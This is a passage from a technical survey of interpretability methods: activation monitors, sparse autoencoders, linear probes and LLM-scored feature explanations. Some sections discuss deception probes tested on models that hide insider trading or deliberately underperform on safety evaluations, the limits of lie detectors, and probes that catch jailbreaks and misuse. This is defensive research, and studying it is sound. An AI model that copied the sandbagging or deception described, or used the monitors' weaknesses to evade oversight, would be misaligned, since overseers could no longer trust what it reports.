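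*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that two related quantities could be read from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, namely how uncertain the model was about the next token and how surprising the last token was given the model's prediction. Moving activations along the pattern for uncertainty barely changed how uncertain the output was, but changing the representation of surprise did have an effect. From stored activations alone, both would have looked like good candidates for steering the model.

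### Who wrote the text

Researchers can save the text a model writes and run the model over it later to recompute the activations. This works because a transformer's activation at one token depends only on the tokens up to that point. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* and got almost the same results from recomputed activations as from the original ones.

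They then tested how exact the replay has to be. Four models read stories from an online forum and judged whether the poster was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. A monitor, a small add-on trained to read the model's internal state, predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. With the original conversation, the monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Putting the same words in a different chat format, or adding an instruction at the start, lowered the AUROC only slightly, and the better of these two versions was within about 0.014 of the original. Paraphrasing the story lowered the AUROC to between 0.87 and 0.91.

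Some of that loss is unavoidable because a paraphrase can change what the model would have said without the hint, but the label still describes the original run. The models also answered with a single token, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer text that a model has written.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that authorship does matter for longer text. They gave five chat models answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. They then kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced only the assistant's turns with text written by Qwen 2.5 3B. The directions that tracked uncertainty and surprise in this text were nearly perpendicular to those for the model's own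 text, so a probe for uncertainty trained on one kind of text could fail on the other. But Qwen 2.5 3B is much smaller than the model that read its text, so part of the difference may reflect weaker writing rather than authorship.

Whether this spoils probes in practice seems to depend on what they are meant to detect. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, using examples written by four language models. With 590 examples, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on which model wrote the examples. Any competent writer can supply examples of high-stakes conversations, because the stakes are a property of the conversation itself. Lying is different because it depends on the model's own state, which someone else's text may not reproduce.

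Lie detectors are also sensitive to their training dataset. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, 2026) used linear probes to flag lies in the data for training language models. Probes trained on one dataset and used on another could flag too many honest answers to be practical.

Text written in advance can also reveal the answer. In four of the six hallucination datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. On one of these, comparing wording gave an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model's internals. They estimate that such datasets inflate reported scores by up to 0.43. In two datasets, models had answered freely. The best probes reached about 0.91 on one of these, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the other. The inflation is mainly a fault in the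 datasets and isn't evidence that models process their own text differently, but collecting the model's own answers avoids it.

For tools that learn without labels, the gains from self-generated text have been small. When *Building Better Activation Oracles* replaced web text with the model's own reasoning in part of an oracle's training, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.274, on a scale where 0 is chance. The paper's explanation is that an oracle can often continue a web page from the preceding words alone, without learning much about what the model represents.

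In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text and measured what share of latents appeared in both. For Pythia 2.8B, the share was 29% with text the model had generated and 13–22% with collections of instructions and answers. Pythia had never been trained to follow instructions, so those collections were unlike its training data. But in five other models, web text did as well as the models' own text or slightly better. This may be because web text makes up much of what language models are trained on.

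### Choices that later users can't undo

The choice of which activations to save limits what others can later find in them. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, a probe's AUROC was 0.741 one-fifth of the way through the network and 0.898 near the end. Someone who had saved only the early layer would have greatly underestimated how much information the model held. Similarly, if only an average across tokens is saved, no one can recover the activations for individual tokens.

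Numerical precision is another such choice. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran their models with four bits per weight so that the largest would fit on one graphics processor. On one dataset, Qwen3 32B produced invalid numbers in four layers, so they had to extract the activations again at eight bits. Invalid numbers are easy to spot, but a smaller loss of accuracy might have gone unnoticed in the stored activations.

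Reusing stored activations can also hide noise. If ten researchers fit probes to the same 500 answers, their results will agree partly because they share the same sampling noise. Chanin turned off caching in the SAEBench audit so that each repeat would be independent. When only one store exists, researchers can estimate the noise by resampling it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, resampled their 75 test articles with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated the result each time. This shows how much the result varies with the particular articles used, but not the effect of a choice that applies to all of them.

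The length of the text is one such choice. Delisle and Tan scored the same published SAE for Pythia 160M on text cut into pieces of different lengths. It left 2.4% of the variance in the activations unexplained with pieces of 128 tokens, and 11.9% with pieces of 2,049 tokens. Cutting text into shorter pieces creates more first tokens, which have very unusual activations.

### The first-token problem

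In many language models, a few entries of the activation become enormous at a few tokens, most often the first. These massive activations attract attention from later tokens, largely regardless of the text's content. They are so large that most of the variation among activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

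This makes an SAE look better than it is. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

U = w · U₁ + (1 − w) · U₂

where U is the unexplained share of all the variance, U₁ is the unexplained share along PC1, and U₂ is the unexplained share in all other directions. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to 0. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 1 − w is only about 0.0011. The SAE left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but this added just 0.33 × 0.0011, or about 0.0004, to the total. The SAE therefore appeared to explain 99.96% of the variance.

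PC1 also makes some latents arbitrary. Suppose PC1 is the horizontal direction in a plane and an SAE has to produce the vector (1, 0). It can use one latent with direction (1, 0), or two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 0.83, whose vertical parts cancel. Many other combinations work equally well, and SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different ones.

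Removing the first latent of the pair leaves (0.5, −0.67), which now has a large vertical error. This makes the language model perform worse, so a researcher who ranks latents by the damage their removal causes will put this one near the top. In the five worst-affected models, an average of between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed, whereas only 19 to 27 would be expected among 50 latents picked at random.

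Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the PC1 part of each activation before training the SAE and add it back to the SAE's output afterwards. They compared standard SAEs with SAEs trained this way:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 latents with a match in another seed, affected models | 4–39.5% | 73–99.5% |
| The same, Gemma 2 2B | 87% | 93.5% |
| The same, Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 94.5% |
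| Successful grammar edits, GPT-2 | 0% | 7.1% |
| Successful grammar edits, Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 37.5% |
| Successful grammar edits, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 2.0% |

The grammar test involved changing five of the top 50 latents to make the model switch between "is" and "are". The better ranking helped, but success was still rare in two of the three models. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by less than 5% in the other models. Even with the remedy, only 44–68% of all latents in the dictionary had a match in an SAE trained with another seed, so massive activations explain the instability of the top-ranked latents but not of SAEs in general.

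A simpler precaution is to leave out the first token. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% or less, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B and about 92% in Pythia 1.4B. Even in Llama, it worked only when the software had added a marker at the start of the text; without the marker, PC1 still accounted for 91%. It therefore makes sense to measure PC1's share again after dropping the token. The token can be dropped from stored activations only if the file records each activation's position, and it can't be removed from an average that already includes it.

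Many published SAEs are barely affected. Lieberum and colleagues left out the markers at the start and end of each text. Delisle and Tan tested the SAEs from that project and from *Llama Scope*, and found that the unexplained variance was typically only 2–5% higher outside PC1 than overall. The risk is greater for someone who saves the activations for every token and trains on the raw vectors.

### When the model has to run again

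Delisle and Tan could see from saved activations that PC1 dominated the variance and that different SAEs reconstructed it differently. But they had to run the language model to learn whether it depended on PC1. When they replaced the PC1 part of Qwen's activations with its average, the model's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, so their remedy adds PC1 back.

*Represented but misread* (2026) combines the two kinds of work in a study of how language models represent who wrote a text. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on a model before this stage worked almost as well on the same model afterwards when they read activations from the text itself. That comparison needs only saved activations from both versions, but finding which activations carried the change in the models' answers required patching between the two versions. From the middle of the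 network onwards, the activations at the positions after the text carried the change.

Researchers can use a stored dataset to find out whether a given probe can read a property, which saved layers and positions it works best at, whether it still works on other texts or another version of the model, and which of two probes is more accurate. They need to run the model to find out whether it uses the information, or what it would write if they changed the prompt or an activation.

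A store can include the results of an intervention that somebody has already run. Oldfield and colleagues ran the model on each forum story with and without the hint and recorded both answers. They could then train a monitor on the runs without the hint to predict whether adding it would change the answer. But they had to run the model both ways to get the labels, and checking the monitor's predictions for a new kind of hint would require running the model again.

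## Linear probes compared with heavier methods

Fitting a linear probe to saved activations takes seconds, while training an SAE can take billions of tokens. Whether the heavier method is worth the effort depends on what we can conclude from a probe's score and on how the two methods compare on the same task.

### Two ways to fit a probe

A linear probe scores each activation a as w · a + b, where w is a direction and b is an offset. If the score is positive, the probe predicts "yes". Probing methods differ in how they set w and b.

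The difference-of-means probe needs no training. It takes the average activation of each class, μ₁ for true statements and μ₀ for false ones, and puts the boundary halfway between them:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

b = −w · (μ₁ + μ₀)/2

The logistic probe converts the score into a probability p that the statement is true:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · a + b)))

Training then looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

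where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The last term penalises large weights, which would otherwise grow without limit whenever the probe can separate the classes perfectly.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. A true statement moves the activation by (1, 0) and a false one by (−1, 0). The topic also moves it, by (2, 2) for cities and (−2, −2) for numbers.

| Statement | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score |
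|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (3, 2) | 6 | 2 |
| True, about a number | (−1, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| False, about a city | (1, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| False, about a number | (−3, −2) | −6 | −2 |

The average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the difference-of-means probe has w = (2, 0) and b = 0. It gets two of the four statements wrong, because the topic changes its score more than the truth does. The logistic probe has w = (2, −2) and b = 0, which cancels out the topic, so it gives both true statements a probability of 0.88 and both false ones 0.12.

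The ranking reverses for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement about a city gives (3, 2), which is the activation of the true one. Adding (2, −2) gives (3, 0), which no statement produces. This fits the result from Marks and Tegmark described earlier, in which the difference-of-means direction steered much better than the other direction.

### What a high score proves

A probe is a small trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by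 memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could also memorise nearly all the random labels, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't reliably help.

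Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and a probe can often use it to predict part of speech.

This explanation also exposes a weakness in the method. Control accuracy is supposed to measure the probe alone, but it depends on how easily the probe can read the word from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic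 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, even if it ends up just as accurate.

Recent studies design their controls to rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a given activation from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control probes therefore learned from labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The gap can be much clearer on a simple task, such as tracking parity (whether a count is odd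 or even). In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on networks trained for this task were at least 99.97% accurate, while controls with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

Barez and colleagues overstate what high selectivity shows when they write that it means the activations genuinely encode the property. Random labels can reveal memorisation, but they can't reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut correlated with the real label. The truth probe that turned out to track obedience would probably have passed a control task easily.

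### Why random features can be enough

An accurate, selective probe that is free of shortcuts may still be weak evidence of how the network organises information, according to Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Even a network with random weights allows accurate linear probes if it is wide enough. Each of its units computes an arbitrary curve of the input, and a weighted sum of enough different curves can approximate almost any smooth function. For example, a sum of waves can approximate a straight line over a limited range. A linear probe computes such a weighted sum, so it can recover a property that the network never learned anything about.

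Their remedy is to run the prediction in reverse as well. An ordinary, forward probe predicts the property z from the activation f. The reverse test predicts the activation from the property and asks how much of the activation's variance this explains:

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

Here W and μ give the best linear prediction, and E is the average over inputs. For example, let z be uniformly random between −1 and 1, and let the activation be (z, 3z²). A forward probe reads z perfectly from the first entry. The variance of z is 0.33 and the variance of 3z² is 0.80, but a linear function of z explains none of the variance in the second entry. The reverse score is therefore 0.33/(0.33 + 0.80), or about 0.29.

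Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew the answer. They picked random points in a square, turned each point's two coordinates into 256 random waves, and fed the waves to a small network. They compared untrained networks with networks trained to report the coordinates through a linear output layer.

Once the width reached about 100, forward probes could read the coordinates from an untrained network as well as from a trained one, but the untrained network's reverse score levelled off near 0.2. At a width of 1,024, networks trained with and without weight decay both had a forward score of 1.000, but the reverse score was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it. This is probably because a linear layer needs large weights to read a coordinate that causes only small changes in the activation. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours networks in which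 the coordinates account for most of the variation in the activation.

The evidence from real models comes only from vision. One of the models, DINOv3, processed drawn scenes of people and animals. Linear probes recovered the figures' positions from its activations with an R² of 0.88, compared with at most 0.66 for the same network with random weights. Predicting the activations from the positions gave reverse R² scores of 0.18 and 0.02, respectively. Training clearly made the representation of position much stronger, but position still accounted for less than a fifth of the variance in the trained model's activations. Across three DINOv3 models of increasing size, the probes' R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

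Kutluozen and colleagues say that their tests would work unchanged on language models, but a low reverse score would be hard to interpret there. A language model represents thousands of concepts, so truth could have its own direction and still account for a tiny share of the variance, especially in models where massive activations account for most of it. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the test undervalues rare features and features in superposition. The test can refute the claim that a model is organised mainly around some property, but few people who build lie detectors claim that. Comparing a probe with one trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model is easier to interpret.

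In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) take a more favourable view of linear probes. They argue that because a transformer's output layer and part of its attention read activations through linear maps, any information passed on this way must lie in directions that stay the same across contexts. Their theorem covers only features that such a map can already read, so it assumes much of what they set out to explain.

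In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a small neural network. In some runs the transformer got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. The probe also succeeded in runs where the model's representations of the numbers happened to form a circle. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations.

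### 113 datasets and a stronger baseline

A probe trained on SAE latents might outperform an ordinary probe because it could use a few latents that each stand for a concept, instead of thousands of activation entries with no clear meaning. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

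The SAE probes were sparse probes that used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were logistic regression on the activations themselves and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

With so many SAEs to choose from, one could easily come out ahead by luck. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the baselines. For each dataset, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

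The researchers expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a probe restricted to meaningful concepts should be more robust. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half the labels. The SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions, and they tended to do worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

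A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations it scored only 0.64, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The latent depended heavily on the English words, even though its description sounded like a concept.

An earlier study from Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. It had used each latent's strongest firing anywhere in the text, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried this too. Their SAE probes had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both saw only the last token. When the SAE probes could use every token and the baselines still saw only the last, the figure rose to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baselines access to every token as well, with a probe that learns two vectors, q to decide which tokens matter and v to read them:

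score = Σₜ αₜ (aₜ · v), where αₜ = e^(aₜ · q) / Σₛ e^(aₛ · q)

The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent gain had come from a weak baseline. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post about the project, describes how promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on the alternative.

Kantamneni and colleagues caution that probing is a proxy for usefulness, and that even a list of the model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage.

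### Harmful requests and steering

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to practical safety work, detecting whether a user has harmful intent. They tested their probes on jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. They hoped that a probe using only a few SAE latents would rely less on accidental features of the jailbreaks it was trained on. The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed surprisingly well for a method that takes so little compute.

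The comparison slightly favoured the linear probes, because the DeepMind team had used SAEs to find and remove spurious correlations from the dataset before training the probes. Even so, the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this experiment. Other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and the clear successes were mostly on narrow tasks such as detecting regular expressions (patterns that programmers use to search text).

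*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards a concept and for detecting the concept in text. Prompting was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Methods that read the model's activations were best for detection, with difference-of-means among the leaders. SAEs weren't competitive at either. The paper also introduces a method that learns a single direction for each concept and does reasonably well at both.

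*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the steering result. It applies AxBench's ratings to Gemma 2 9B with data from Stack Exchange forums, and claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. If both results are right, the ranking depends on details such as the layer, the concepts and how researchers choose a latent for each concept. Either way, prompting needs no access to activations, so it is the baseline that other methods should outperform when the only goal is to change a model's output.

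### The case for methods that need no labels

All these comparisons start with a property that someone has already named and labelled. Defenders of SAEs think they are mainly useful for finding properties nobody thought to label. The spurious correlations in DeepMind's dataset are one example, and Kantamneni and colleagues give two more. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that separated the two fairly well fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

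The other example was a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on bad grammar, but it also fired on many sentences labelled grammatical, and most of those contained mistakes. Three language models checked 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues showed that logistic regression could have led them to both discoveries. That weakens the case for SAEs, but the researchers had first found each problem with an SAE, so they knew what to look for when they tried the simpler method. A fairer test would give two teams the same flawed dataset and one method each. The SAE also kept one advantage, since the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels.

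Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objects to using probing experiments to judge SAEs. He argues that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, so even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. He also thinks that a probe used as a classifier, without any attempt to understand its direction, isn't an interpretability method. In his view, if such a probe beats an SAE, the task didn't need interpretability.

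Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a clear gap between the methods suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He added that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them. Marks's objection is fair in theory, but Nanda's point matters more to anyone choosing a tool.

Marks sees a more important use for SAEs when researchers know about a problem but have no data that isolates it. As in the SCR metric described earlier, his example is a classifier that predicts professions from biographies after training on data where profession always coincides with gender. A person can read descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and remove the ones about gender, without needing any biographies that break the correlation, such as those of male nurses. Marks hopes the same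 approach could distinguish a model that outputs what it believes from one that outputs what its user believes, when both look honest.

His example has since become less impressive, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. One commenter doubted that the problem would come up often in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data instead. That is probably right for gender and professions, but it is less clear for deception, where the shortage of labelled data is hard to fix.

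### Probes for deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to use a simple probe for this purpose. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with simple material, such as factual statements paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including cases where a model hides insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, a probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

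These scores are high, but a 1% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when deception is rare. If 100 in a million responses are deceptive, the probe catches at least 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves considered the performance too low for a robust defence. The correction by Cooney and colleagues, described earlier, shows that a catch rate can also depend heavily on how researchers set the threshold.

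Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built a broader test, *Liars' Bench*, with more than 70,000 lies and honest responses from four open models. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in whether they are about the world or the model itself. The detectors they tested, some of which read activations, consistently missed certain kinds of lie. The detectors did worst when a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied, which is where a probe would be most useful.

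Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test such a probe. To label an example "deceptive", they need to know what the model believes and whether it intends to mislead, and a model that lies because its prompt told it to may only be following instructions or playing a part. The paper considers several workarounds and judges them valuable but insufficient on their own. SAEs and other detectors face the same difficulty, because researchers need trustworthy examples to measure how well any detector works.

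### Probes in a commercial product

Misuse is easier to label, since a knowledgeable person can usually tell from a conversation whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, describes probes developed to detect misuse and reports that the findings informed probes now running in Gemini models.

The main difficulty for Kramár and colleagues was that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages over all the tokens in a prompt. If 50 tokens of a 500-token prompt are about an attack, they make up a tenth of the average. In a prompt of 50,000 tokens, they make up a thousandth and barely affect it. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring tokens instead, which helped with long texts. They also needed more varied training data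 to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns and new jailbreaks.

The best balance of accuracy and cost came from combining a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running Gemini, because it uses activations that already exist, so it can check everything and pass only the uncertain cases to the slower model. The same setup would make the 10,000 false alarms in the deception example more manageable, but only if the second model could tell a lie from an honest answer.

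### New combinations of familiar features

Varied training data can't include every combination of features a deployed model will meet. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that superposition makes new combinations a problem for linear probes, even when the model represents each feature as a direction.

An example with three features in two dimensions shows why. Let their directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6), and let two features be active at a time, each with strength 1. A researcher trains a difference-of-means probe to detect feature 1:

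| Active features | Activation | Score w · a | Above the threshold of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | (1, 1) | 2.4 | Yes, correctly |
| 2 and 3 (training) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −1.2 | No, correctly |
| 1 and 3 (new) | (0.2, −0.6) | 0 | No, wrongly |

The probe's direction is the difference between the two training activations, (1.8, 0.6), and its threshold is halfway between their scores. The probe classifies both training activations correctly but misses feature 1 in the new combination. The new activation, (0.2, −0.6), still contains the information that feature 1 is present, since features 1 and 3 are the only pair that can produce it with positive strengths.

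To recover the features, a method has to search for a small set of directions that add up to the activation. This search, called sparse coding, needs far fewer dimensions than a linear readout. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has around 4,000. These estimates leave out constant factors, so they give only the rough scale.

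An SAE should in principle be able to recognize a feature in new combinations, because its encoder isn't linear. To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated synthetic activations in which feature 1 appeared with one half of the other features in training and with the other half in the test. With up to 500 features, the linear probe had an accuracy of 0.83 on the new combinations. Sparse coding reached 0.92 when it had to learn the directions from data, and about 0.97 when given the true ones. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe.

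The researchers then kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the full search. This barely helped, so the main problem was the directions the SAEs had learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* supports this conclusion. On its synthetic data, three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. SAEs did much better on SynthSAEBench, so the result depends on how researchers generate the data. With thousands of features, sparse coding also failed to learn the right directions and did worse than the linear probe.

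The differences are small on real activations. Across eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, accuracy averaged 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for an SAE. But these tests didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark does this for concepts in natural text. The bracket test for truth probes comes close to doing so, but a probe can fail it because it tracks obedience, even without any superposition.

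## Language models as scorers of feature explanations

SAE latents come without labels, and a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of them, too many for people to describe by hand. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed having one language model describe what makes a neuron fire and another test the description. SAE researchers adopted this method, and its scores are now the usual evidence that an SAE's latents are interpretable.

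### From firing patterns to a score

The details vary, but most versions follow the same steps:

1. Run the network and its SAE over a collection of texts and record how strongly the latent fires on every token.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, about ten passages in which the latent fires strongly, and ask for an explanation of a sentence or two, such as "names of days of the week".
3. Pick other passages for the test, some in which the latent fires and some in which it doesn't.
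4. Give the explanation and the test passages to a second language model, the scorer, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations, and average the result over a sample of latents.

Step 3 needs care because most latents fire rarely. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. Ten random passages of 32 tokens would include no firing about 97% of the time, and a test without any firings can't show whether the explanation is right. Researchers therefore add passages where they know the latent fires.

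The original test is simulation, in which the scorer predicts a number for every token. The score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions p, over all tokens t of all test passages together:

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are averages. A perfect prediction gives 1 and an uninformative one gives about 0. The scorer has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale. If the latent's activations on "We met on Tuesday" are 0, 0, 0 and 6, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 2 and 8, the correlation is 0.97.

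Two cheaper tests ask yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and judges whether anything in it fits the explanation. In fuzzing, the passage has marks around some of its tokens, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit. If A is the share of firing examples that the scorer accepts and R is the share of non-firing examples that it rejects, then

balanced accuracy = ½(A + R)

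A scorer that always answers yes gets ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, whatever the share of firing examples. Some studies report an AUROC for these two tests instead. According to published estimates for a 70-billion-parameter scorer and 100,000 latents, simulation costs about $3,600 and detection costs $588, which helps explain why the yes-or-no tests are popular.

### Answering without the explanation

A good score should mean that the explanation helped the scorer predict the latent. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checked this on fuzzing tests stored by Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE latents. The sample covered 1,001 test runs on 500 random latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small, with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer in nearly all runs.

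Each run has 20 firing examples and 5 non-firing ones. Neuronpedia cuts each firing example as a 17-token window around the token where the latent fires most strongly, so that token is usually the ninth, in the centre. The software then marks the tokens on which the latent fires strongly. Non-firing examples have no such tokens, so it marks random ones instead. However, it restarts the random number generator for each non-firing example, so it marks the same positions in all of them.

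Suppose a latent fires on names of colours. A firing example might have "red" as its ninth and centre token, which is marked, while a non-firing example has marks on its second, fifth, eleventh and fourteenth tokens. A rule that answers yes whenever the centre token is marked might accept 19 of the 20 firing examples and reject all 5 others, for a balanced accuracy of ½(0.95 + 1) = 0.975. The score would be the same if the explanation were "names of rivers", because the rule uses neither the explanation nor the text.

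On the stored tests, the rule scored 0.979 and the language models averaged 0.838. Chen found similar cues in other test data:

| Test data | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Yes if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Yes unless the number of marks is the one used for non-firing examples | 0.969 | 0.838 |
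| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | The same | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, a widely used open-source pipeline | Yes unless one particular position has a mark | 0.978 | No stored runs |
| OpenAI's simulation data, GPT-2 XL | Predict firing throughout the first five passages | 0.227 (correlation) | 0.160 (correlation) |

The Gemma row rests on only 12 latents. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so these rules have nothing to work with there.

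The last row involves a different cue. OpenAI's test sets combine passages in which the neuron fires strongly with random ones, and the files list the strongest five first. Suppose two passages of four tokens have activations 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0. Predicting 1 for every token of the first passage and 0 for every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.38 without identifying the token that made the neuron fire. GPT-4, which produced the published predictions, didn't see the order of the files, but a scorer can also get credit for recognising little more than which passages the neuron fires strongly in.

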